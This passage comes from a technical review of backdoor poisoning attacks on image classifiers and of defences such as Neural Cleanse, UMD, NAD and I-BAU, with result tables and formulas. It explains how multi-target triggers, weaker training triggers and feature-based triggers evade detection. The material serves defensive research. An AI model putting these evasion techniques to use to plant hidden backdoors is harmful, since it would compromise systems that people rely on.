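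The poisoning rate also affects how well the defences work. The next table shows the ASR that remains after Neural Cleanse and ABL, with the simple assignment of targets.

| Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse, 2 targets | Neural Cleanse, 10 targets | ABL, 2 targets | ABL, 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 34.8% | 40.9% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.4% | 45.4% | 43.4% | 34.8% | 10.3% |
| 0.6% | 30.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 44.1% |
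| 5% | 90.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 79.0% |

ABL still works at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, for every number of targets Wang and colleagues tried and with the better assignment too. The weakness of the attack can't be the whole reason, since Neural Cleanse left almost all of the 43.8% in place. The result is surprising because Li and colleagues found that models learn poisoned pictures faster when there are more of them, which should make ABL work better at high rates. ABL may do better at 0.2% because it sets aside 500 pictures, enough to include all 100 poisoned ones at that rate but at most a fifth of the 2,500 at 5%. Whatever the cause, an attacker who expects ABL has to poison more of the data, which gives other defences more to find.

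Neural Cleanse also does better against two targets at low poisoning rates, but the standard deviations are around 30 points, so it again succeeds in some runs and fails in others. The jump from 6.0% to 90.3% therefore applies to heavy poisoning, and the second target protects the attacker less reliably when fewer pictures are poisoned.

An attacker with several targets also has less control over each outcome. If a trigger makes the model classify dogs as frogs, the attacker cannot use the same trigger to make it classify a dog as a truck. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to accept any face as the administrator's needs a single target, so defences against single-target attacks remain relevant in such cases.

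### Separate triggers, free choice of target and shared features

The attacker can get more control by giving each target its own trigger. This also defeats the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, but for a different reason. The search now finds a small trigger for every infected class, and when there are many of these, none of them is an outlier. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on a dataset with 43 classes of traffic signs, and their test became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors. The search still worked, so they ignored the outlier test and repaired every class with its recovered trigger. This cut average ASR to 2.8% even when all 43 classes had backdoors. The same remedy is unlikely to work against a single trigger with many targets, because searching class by class doesn't recover that trigger.

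*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar failure of the outlier test for a CIFAR-10 model with several targets. The highest anomaly index was 1.65, so Neural Cleanse classified the model as clean.

Some of the other defences work better when each target class has its own trigger. Wang and colleagues tested IBD against an older attack that uses patches of different intensities for different classes. IBD reduced the ASR to below 40% with two, five, eight or ten targets, but it left an ASR of 72.5% against an attack in which ten targets shared one trigger. Each patch in the older attack leads to one class, so the model overfits to it as it does to the trigger in a single-target attack.

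An attacker can give every class its own trigger without poisoning much of the training data. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, using nearly invisible triggers, and reports ASRs of up to 91.3%, at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, or roughly two pictures per class. By comparison, poisoning 120 pictures per class would take up about a tenth of the training set. The attack needs so few because the triggers for similar classes reinforce one another, so a poisoned picture for one class also helps the attack on its neighbours.

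*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) lets the attacker choose the target at the moment of the attack. A second network takes a picture and any class the attacker names, and produces a faint trigger that sends the picture to that class. In the notation for the target rule, the target no longer depends on $y$. With half of the training data poisoned, ASR was at least 99.9% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points. Planting a different patch for each class gave an ASR of 99.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Doan and colleagues report that Marksman easily bypasses defences designed for one target. But their attacker needs much more power than the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two networks train together, so the attacker must control the training and hand over a finished model. The victim therefore cannot use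 a defence such as ABL, which requires control of training.

In all these attacks, whether the trigger works can depend only on the true class. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes it depend on a feature that some members of every class share. In their example, sunglasses fool a face-recognition model only if the wearer is smiling. Smiling is irrelevant to telling people apart, so nobody testing the model would have a reason to treat smiling faces separately. Ma and colleagues call this a horizontal class backdoor because it cuts across the classes. They tested eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, and none was robust, even with a small white square as the trigger. The 99% requirement is again the likely reason Neural Cleanse failed, since the true trigger works only on the smiling faces.

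### Detectors built for many targets

Wang and colleagues ran the six defences largely as their designers intended, so their experiment doesn't show what a defender who expects several targets could do. Such a defender could use a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed in Neural Cleanse for finding backdoors that affect only some source classes. It searches for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes. In the ten-target example, the search for a pattern that makes the model classify birds as cats would find the white square.

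Pairs create a new problem, because even a clean model usually has a few pairs with a very small trigger, perhaps because the two classes look alike. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, tested a detector that simply looked for unusually small pair triggers, and it raised a false alarm on all ten of their clean models. UMD itself, whose name stands for unsupervised model detection, also checks whether the trigger found for one pair works on another. For pairs $a$ and $b$, the transferability is

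$$T_{ab} = \Pr\big[\, f(\delta_a(x)) = t_b \;\big|\; x \text{ belongs to class } s_b \,\big]$$

where $\delta_a$ adds the trigger found for pair $a$, and $s_b$ and $t_b$ are the source and target of pair $b$. If birds become cats and ships become trucks because of the same white square, then the pattern recovered from the birds will also turn ships into trucks. A pattern that exploits the natural likeness of two classes usually won't do anything of the sort.

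UMD builds up a group of pairs whose triggers work on one another but not on pairs outside the group, with at most one target for each source class. It always finds some such group, even in a clean model, so it then tests whether the triggers in the group are unusually small compared with those outside. The threshold depends on the number $N$ of pairs outside the group:

$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

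Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\beta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, set at 5%. A model with ten classes has 90 pairs. If UMD puts ten of them in the group, $N$ is 80 and the threshold is about 3.2. Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold of 2 would be too low, because a few of the 80 ordinary values would exceed it by chance.

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with five earlier detectors. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that three of them classified correctly. K-Arm was the strongest of the five, but setting its threshold requires models already known to be clean or backdoored.

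| Model | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | threshold set in advance | 90% |
| All classes to one target | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two classes, each with its own target | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Five classes, each with its own target | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight classes, each with its own target | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All ten classes, each with its own target | 30% | 45% | 95% |

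Neural Cleanse does poorly here even with one target, probably because half of the attacks used a large X-shaped disturbance instead of a patch. UMD's advantage over K-Arm is clear on CIFAR-10 but small on traffic signs, where UMD averaged 91% over all attacks and K-Arm averaged 87%. Xiang and colleagues also used the pairs UMD had found to repair the CIFAR-10 models with several targets. Average ASR fell to 11.2% or less in every setting, and clean accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues tested six defences but not UMD, although it had appeared more than two years earlier. Their results therefore show that defences built for one target fail against several, but not that defences in general do.

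UMD also requires the model's weights, 10 to 20 clean pictures per class, and a type of trigger that its search can reproduce. Xiang and colleagues ran two searches side by side, one for patches and one for faint patterns over the whole picture, and needed a third, inside the network, for warps and blended images. The pairs must also share a trigger. When each of three targets had its own trigger, Xiang and colleagues had UMD look for several groups in turn, and it found 28 of 30 triggers. UMD detected only six of ten clean-label attacks.

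A horizontal backdoor would be a harder test, because UMD looks for class pairs and the trigger in a horizontal backdoor works on only part of each class. UMD is also limited by the number of pairs it must search, which grows with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, and the 43 traffic signs, the largest set that Xiang and colleagues tried, have 1,806. For the thousand classes that Lin and colleagues attacked, a defender would have to run 999,000 searches.

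## When the attacker changes the type of trigger

An attacker who wants a single target can still try to evade a defence by changing the trigger. Wang and colleagues used the white square in every run, so their experiment doesn't cover warps or blended pictures. Abad and colleagues varied the trigger. After surveying 183 defence papers, they ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 published defences, five attacks, four networks and three datasets. The datasets were MNIST (grey handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. Three networks were convolutional, meaning that they process a picture by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The fourth was a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and ran every defence with the default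 settings in its published code.

### The five triggers

Three of the triggers are a patch (BadNets), a faint overlay (Blended) and a warp (WaNet). WaNet applies the same warp every time, but how the pixels change depends on the picture. It therefore has no fixed pattern that a defender could find and paste onto every picture.

These three triggers have no effect on a model until it trains on poisoned data. The attacker computes the other two using a trained model. AdvDoor uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes an ordinary model misclassify many pictures. The attacker adds it to training pictures and changes their labels, which strengthens a weakness that the model would have had anyway. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose pattern imitates the features that a model most strongly associates with the target class. When added to correctly labelled trucks,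 the pattern resembles what the model would learn about trucks anyway, unlike a white square.

The table gives the ASR that Abad and colleagues measured with no defence, averaged over the four networks.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Opaque patch | Changed | 100.0% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | Changed | 100.0% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
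| WaNet | Slight warp | Changed | 77.5% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| AdvDoor | Computed perturbation | Changed | 4.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | Computed class features | Correct | 0.1% | 68.7% | 0.9% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so the experiment compares all five triggers only on that dataset. Narcissus did not work on ImageNet-1K partly because the whole target class makes up about a thousandth of the data, well below the lowest of the four poisoning rates.

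Other researchers have also had trouble with WaNet. *CEPA* (2024) needed 900 poisoned pictures per class for WaNet on CIFAR-10, where 100 were enough for the other triggers. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that WaNet could not produce a successful attack on CIFAR-100. The dataset and the poisoning budget therefore limit which triggers an attacker can use.

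### What the defences rely on

Most of the findings concern six of the defences. Two of them, NAD and I-BAU, repair a trained model with a small set of clean images. The other four need the poisoned training data.

**Spectral Signatures** is the oldest. The defender trains a model on the suspicious data and records its internal representation $R(x)$ of each picture, a list of numbers from one of its layers. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out, the defender then takes the classes one at a time, subtracts the class average $\hat R$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. Each picture gets the score

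$$\big((R(x)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains. This works if the poisoned pictures form a separate group inside the target class, since the gap between the groups is then the largest source of variation. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that the method removed many and often all of the poisoned examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack whose poisoned pictures lie close to the clean ones in this space. The defender had 800 pictures, including 100 poisoned ones, and could flag 135. For most pairs of source and target classes, the method found none of the 100.

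**Neural Attention Distillation (NAD)** starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean pictures. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, call this copy the teacher and the original model the student. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor in the teacher but often leaves some of it. The defender then trains the student on the same pictures while making it attend to the same regions as the teacher. At layer $l$, the activations $F^l$ consist of many channels, each of which is a small map of the picture. The attention map adds up their squares:

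$$\mathcal{A}(F^l)=\sum_i |F^l_i|^2$$

The student's loss is its ordinary classification loss plus $\beta$ times the distance between the two attention maps, after scaling each to length one and summing over layers:

$$\ell_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_l\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)\|}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)\|}\right\|$$

The subscripts stand for teacher and student. A backdoored student's attention is concentrated on the trigger, and the extra term discourages this. NAD therefore relies on the teacher's attention having moved away from the trigger after training on clean images. In the original tests, with 5% of the clean training data, NAD cut average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 37.4%.

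**I-BAU** has the defender play both sides. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) formulates the repair as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are clean pictures. The inner step searches for the single pattern $\delta$ that does most damage when added to all of them, and the outer step retrains the model to ignore it. The paper describes this as free of assumptions about the trigger, and calls I-BAU the only defence that generalised across all eleven attacks it tested. But the formula does contain an assumption, because it covers patterns that are small and that the attacker adds to the picture. A warp is neither an added pattern nor the same change in every picture, although in practice I-BAU often removes warps anyway.

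**PDB**, short for proactive defensive backdoor, plants a second backdoor during training. The defender stamps their own trigger on some training pictures and changes the labels by a reversible rule, such as moving each class to the next in the list. At run time, the defender stamps every incoming picture with this trigger and reverses the rule on the output. If the picture also carries the attacker's trigger, the defender's should override it, which relies on the defender's trigger being stronger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) groups PDB with Anti-Backdoor Learning as defences that are effective because they assume a more powerful defender.

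**Trap and Replace** (2022) divides the network into a larger and a smaller part. During training on the poisoned data, the larger part must also reconstruct the input image, which forces it to keep general information about the image. According to the paper, the backdoor then collects in the smaller part, which the defender replaces with one trained on clean images. The method depends on the reconstruction task keeping the backdoor out of the larger part.

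*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) introduces **Metasift**, which picks out about 5% of a dataset as clean for the defender to use in another defence. It takes only two passes through the data. The method relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them, because their labels don't follow from anything the model has learned. This reasoning applies better to mislabelled pictures than to the correctly labelled ones in a clean-label attack.

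### What changed with the trigger

The trigger made little difference on MNIST. NAD and PDB left an ASR of roughly 10 to 18% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with clean accuracy between 92 and 99%. These rates may overstate how much of the backdoor remains, because Abad and colleagues count triggered inputs that already belong to the target class, which gives even a clean model an ASR of about 10%.

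The trigger mattered much more on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of patch and blended triggers to 1% or less, with a clean accuracy of 60 to 70%. No defence worked well against Narcissus. Metasift and a defence called AIBD achieved the lowest ASR, but they reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, reducing the ASR from 69% to about 22% and clean accuracy from 80% to about 53%.

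Narcissus probably resists repair because its pattern looks like genuine features of the target class. Training on clean pictures of trucks makes the model ignore a white square, but it also reinforces whatever makes a truck look like a truck. This fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues that the closer a trigger is to an ordinary feature, the more damage the defender does by removing it. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on sets of ten poisoned models, and the detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

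This protection comes with a lower attack success rate. On CIFAR-100, Narcissus succeeded 69% of the time without a defence, about 30 percentage points less than BadNets, and only 47% of the time on the vision transformer.

The results for each poisoning rate provide a check on these findings. The next table gives averages over triggers and networks at 1% poisoning, the highest rate a clean-label attacker can reach on CIFAR-100.

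| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

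On CIFAR-100, triggers succeed more than 30% of the time on average against NAD and PDB, even though both defences nearly eliminate patch and blended triggers. Some of the other triggers must therefore succeed far more than a third of the time. The averages cover slightly different sets of runs because a defence has no result for settings where it crashed or ran out of time.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift combined a low ASR with a usable model. It left an ASR of at most 0.7% for each of the three working triggers, with a clean accuracy of about 71%. The other defences mostly left the backdoor in place or broke the model, whichever trigger the attacker used. NAD's average ASR of 50% probably has nothing to do with backdoors, since it was the same on models that had never been poisoned. NAD's clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model scores on a thousand classes if it gives the same answer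 for every image. The ASR is then 100% if that answer is the target class and zero if it isn't, so the average is the share of runs in which the model always predicted the target.

Metasift's success is hard to explain, since the same defence left models on CIFAR-100 with a clean accuracy of only 12.6%, even with no attack. Part of the reason may be that five per cent of CIFAR-100 is just 25 pictures per class, which isn't much to train on. But five per cent of ImageNet-1K is only two or three times as many, so some other difference in the set-up must matter too.

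Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB were the most consistent. Consistency is a poor guide to reliability, because I-BAU's ASR on ImageNet-1K comes from a model that misclassifies 98% of clean images.

### Difficulty is not a single scale

Abad and colleagues reject the assumption that triggers can be ranked from easy to hard. If they could be, a defence that stopped the hardest trigger would stop them all, and defenders would only need to test that one. Their example is a defence that left plain BadNets with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

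The example is weaker evidence than it looks that a defence can pass a hard test and fail an easy one. The defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, comes from *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), and Khaddaj and colleagues used it as a baseline. In their experiments it cut the ASR of dirty-label patch attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 1%. On CIFAR-100 it had little effect on any attack, with an average ASR of 65.7% at 1% poisoning and 95.1% at 20%. It therefore seems to have stopped working when the dataset changed, perhaps because its default settings no longer suited the data.

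A comparison in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) provides stronger evidence. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after each of four common defences. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that most affect the model's output when disturbed.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | ANP | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
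| BadNets (2017) | 95.0% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 57.1% | 1.3% |
| Blended (2017) | 99.9% | 96.1% | 84.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| WaNet (2021) | 89.7% | 17.1% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

Fine-Pruning nearly eliminates WaNet's warp but leaves more than half of the BadNets attacks working. Fine-tuning, by contrast, removes BadNets more easily than WaNet. Nguyen and Tran designed the warp to be hard for people to see, which evidently doesn't make it hard to prune. Blended, which is as old as BadNets, defeats all four defences. Two other defences in the same comparison left no more than 1.6% of attacks working for any of the three triggers, so a single defence can cover a range this small. But a researcher who had tested Fine-Pruning only on WaNet would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the two older attacks, BadNets and Blended.

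*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) varies the trigger while keeping the dataset fixed at CIFAR-10. NAD left an ASR of 4.9% for BadNets but 99.8% for the Trojan attack, whose patch the attacker computes to excite particular neurons. I-BAU left at most 18.0% across BadNets, Trojan, Blended, WaNet and a faint pattern of stripes. However, it reduced clean accuracy from 93.0% to 63.9% against Trojan, compared with a loss of about three points against BadNets. An attacker can therefore hurt a defender even when the defence works, by choosing a trigger whose removal greatly reduces clean accuracy.

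### How defence papers test themselves

The survey by Abad and colleagues helps to explain why so many defences looked more general than they were. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset by a wide margin, and only about a fifth of the papers use ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues report that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They write in one place that these defences used no other datasets, but the typical paper uses three, so some of the defences were probably tested on others too. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, but only nine of the 183 measure how stealthy the attacks are, and only one tests a dynamically generated trigger. By the survey's count, the newest of the five most-used attacks dates from 2021.

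Evaluations that use similar attacks miss similar weaknesses in a defence. If researchers develop a defence on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blended, they keep the design choices that work there. Testing the finished defence on the same dataset and attacks then partly measures how well they tuned it to that setting. Adding more patch attacks doesn't show whether the defence works against warps. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising variety over the number of attacks, and including attacks that are stealthy in the pixels, in the network's internal representations, or in its weights.

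Tuning can flatter a defence further. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues chose NAD's $\beta$ separately for each attack. A real defender has to choose one value without knowing the attack. The order matters, because for any defence with an adjustable setting

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\beta}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\beta,a)\ \le\ \min_{\beta}\ \max_{a}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\beta,a)$$

The left side is the worst result when the defender can tune for each attack $a$, and the right side is the best worst-case result that a single setting can achieve. NAD's worst result was 19.6% in the original paper, against Trojan, but its result against the same attack was 99.8% in the later comparison. The undefended models also differed, with clean accuracy of 81.2% in one paper and 93.0% in the other, so tuning may account for only part of the gap.

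Papers can use the same attack name for different triggers. *CEPA* implements the Blended attack with a Hello Kitty picture at a strength of 0.15, while *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) uses random coloured noise over the whole image. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the BadNets patch at a strength of 0.2, which is a small faint square. A defence that looks for small triggers could work against this last version and fail against the other two.

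Some recent papers test more widely. Zhu and colleagues used ten attacks, including four clean-label ones, one of which was Narcissus. Their main results are still for CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K in an appendix. *Checkerboard*, a clean-label attack from 2026, uses only the first hundred classes of ImageNet-1K. Researchers who develop attacks can also inflate their results. *BackFed*, a benchmark for models that many parties train together, found that bugs in the official code of several attacks made them look more successful than they were.

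### BackdoorBench and the limits of the comparison

*BackdoorBench* is the largest effort to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. It began in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences. The latest version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. It tests 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 combinations.

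Wu and colleagues report better results for defences overall. At 5% poisoning on one standard network, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. But their benchmark includes neither Narcissus nor AdvDoor, and its largest dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes of small images. Where the two studies overlap, they mostly agree. Wu and colleagues found that most defences handle BadNets easily, that Blended resists most defences on all four datasets, and that nearly all defences do much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

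To compare so many pairs, they combine the two scores into a defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The rate is convenient for ranking, but it gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. Nobody would deploy a model whose defence cut ASR from 100% to zero but clean accuracy from 90% to 10%, yet that defence would score 0.6, higher than doing nothing.

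Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on models learning poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues sometimes saw the reverse with BadNets, so even this crude trigger can escape the defence. They suggest that random cropping and flipping of pictures during training disrupts the trigger patch because it is so small.

The most serious limitation of the experiments by Abad and colleagues is that they used the defences' default settings. Wu and colleagues found that many defences, especially those that prune neurons, are sensitive to a few settings. NAD, for example, damages clean accuracy if $\beta$ is too large and leaves the Blended backdoor in place if it is too small. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. Using the defaults is fair for ASR, since a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR and so can't tune for it.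 But any defender with a few labelled pictures would notice that NAD had reduced an ImageNet-1K model's clean accuracy to 0.1% and would try other settings. The collapses on ImageNet-1K therefore exaggerate the defender's problem, while the high ASR that NAD and PDB leave on CIFAR-100 represents it more realistically.

The effects of the dataset and the trigger are also hard to separate. The two computed triggers worked on only one dataset, so it is unclear from these runs whether Metasift would stop Narcissus on ImageNet-1K. Larger datasets have more classes and larger pictures and require longer training, any of which could make a default setting stop working. Results also vary by chance. In ten repetitions of one BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Comparisons that hold the dataset fixed are better evidence, and they too suggest that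 the trigger itself matters.

The experiments cover only image classification. For object detection, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found two defences that performed about equally well across five trigger types when the attack changed an object's label. Results varied more when the attack made objects disappear, though the ASR stayed below 50%. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether detectors that score well on standard benchmarks would find backdoors planted in other ways.

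## How many triggers one backdoored model responds to

Most of the experiments so far planted one trigger in each model and tested defences against that trigger alone. But an attacker can plant several triggers in the same model, and a model often responds to patterns that nobody planted. Either way, the defender has more triggers to block. Unplanted triggers can also help the defender, because a search for triggers has more patterns to find.

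### Ten triggers in one model

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of trigger, including a single pixel, a patch, a blended image, a warp and an input-specific trigger called Dynamic. In their parallel setting, they put each trigger on a separate share of the training pictures, as if ten attackers had worked independently. At a total poisoning rate of 10%, each trigger appeared on 1% of the data, or 500 pictures.

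Ten triggers that shared a target class hardly interfered with one another, even though together they used the same amount of poisoned data as a single trigger. On one network, their average attack success rate was 97.95%, compared with 97.96% for models that each had a single trigger on 10% of the data. Clean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 93.1%.

The next table shows the average ASR over the ten triggers and four networks for three ways of choosing targets.

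| Total poisoning rate | Pictures per trigger | Same target for all | Each class to the next | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

Ten pictures are too few for most triggers, although Dynamic still reached 90.3% with the shared target.

In the random-target setting, each trigger seems to have had one randomly chosen target. The formula draws a new label for every poisoned picture, but a model could not learn to predict such labels, and eight of the ten triggers exceeded an ASR of 88% at the highest poisoning rate. The other two, a checkerboard patch (BadNets) and a computed variant of it, reached only 51.6% and 41.8%. Both had been close to 100% with a shared target, so the model probably could not tell them apart and divided its answers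 between their two targets.

In the sequential setting, the model trains on one trigger after another. This can happen when someone downloads a poisoned model and trains it further on poisoned data. New triggers tend to overwrite old ones. The single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the model trained on BadNets, and to 2.5% after it trained on the next trigger. Later training can also revive a trigger. BadNets' ASR had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% when the model trained on Dynamic, perhaps because the two patterns have similar pixels.

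In the hybrid setting, the attacker puts several triggers on the same picture. A model trained on a mixture of four triggers responded to the mixture at least 90% of the time. It also responded to two of the four triggers on their own, 52.9% and 21.4% of the time, although neither had appeared alone in its training data.

### Why a search for one shortcut misses the others

Suppose an attacker plants both the white square and a warp, with "truck" as the target of each. Neural Cleanse finds the square, because it is the smaller change, and the defender retrains the model to ignore it. The retraining includes no warped pictures, so the warp may still work.

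Li, He and colleagues tested four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and UMD. All four worked well when the ten triggers shared a target. Their scores fell by nearly 50% when each class's target was the next class, and by nearly 40% when targets were random. The failures therefore seem to have been caused by the number of targets rather than the number of triggers. UMD's failure is surprising because it detected most all-to-all backdoors in Xiang and colleagues' tests. UMD assumes that each source class has at most one target, which is still true when every class moves to the next one but not when targets are random.

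Removing the backdoors is harder than detecting them, even when the triggers share a target. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) left after each of five defences, each using 500 clean images. "Highest" is the ASR of the trigger that still worked best after the defence.

| Defence | Same target: average | Same target: highest | Each class to the next: average | Random targets: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
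| None | 98.2% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 65.1% | 97.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 42.9% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

ANP has the lowest average for a shared target, but a trigger made of faint stripes still worked against it 42.9% of the time, so Anti-Backdoor Model is better by the minimax measure.

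These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from having ten triggers, because Li, He and colleagues don't report comparable results for the same defences against each trigger alone. Fine-tuning left the blended trigger at 99.1% here, but it also failed against a blended trigger alone in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*. The warping trigger is better evidence that the number of triggers matters, because fine-tuning left it at 95.3% here but removed most of it in the earlier comparison. However, the two studies trained their models differently.

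A defender can also combine methods. In a preliminary test, Li, He and colleagues applied an unlearning step and then either fine-tuning or neuron pruning. Afterwards, the ASR was at most 3% and clean accuracy was above 90%. They don't specify which target rule this test used.

### When a changed trigger still works

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) used a human-guided search to generate several working triggers for poisoned models without the original trigger or the training data. They concluded that a backdoor can't be secret, because anyone with access to the model can exploit it.

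Another study from the same year seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) trained models on a patch three pixels wide and then moved it. Shifting the patch by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening it also weakened the attack, while brightening it had no effect. This suggested a defence that takes very little compute. Flipping every incoming picture from left to right reduced the ASR for BadNets from 100% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it did nothing against a symmetrical trigger.

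The fragility depends partly on how the models were trained. Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly cropped the training pictures before adding the patch, so the patch was always in the same place. A developer who receives pictures that are already poisoned would crop and flip the patch along with the rest of each picture, and the model would probably learn to tolerate some movement. When the researchers varied the patch's position and size during training, the ASR stayed at 100% against both flipping and shrinking.

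In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied trigger strength, such as the opacity of a patch or the severity of a warp, across seven attacks and four datasets. Models trained on a weak trigger usually responded to stronger versions, but models trained on a strong trigger often ignored weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, training with a square at 30% opacity gave an ASR of at least 88.9% at every opacity from 20% to 100%. Training with a solid square gave an ASR of 46.5% at 50% opacity and no better than chance at 20%. A training square at 20% opacity was too faint for the model to learn.

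An attacker can avoid detection by making the trigger fainter in training than in the attack. Spectral Signatures found 98.6% of the poisoned pictures when the square had 90% opacity in training, but only 12.8% when it had 40% opacity. The attacker could still use a solid square later, with an attack success rate of 96.5%. Making the trigger fainter in the attack than in training helps against detectors that inspect inputs. A model trained on a solid square misclassified 91.6% of pictures with a square at 70% opacity, and the fainter square reduced SCALE-UP's area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.96 to 0.62.

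### Planning a family of triggers

An attacker can also design one trigger so that many others will work. In *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), the victim's model trains on one trigger, the anchor, and the attacker later uses a family of triggers that were absent from training. Each is a pattern that works on many pictures, like the white square.

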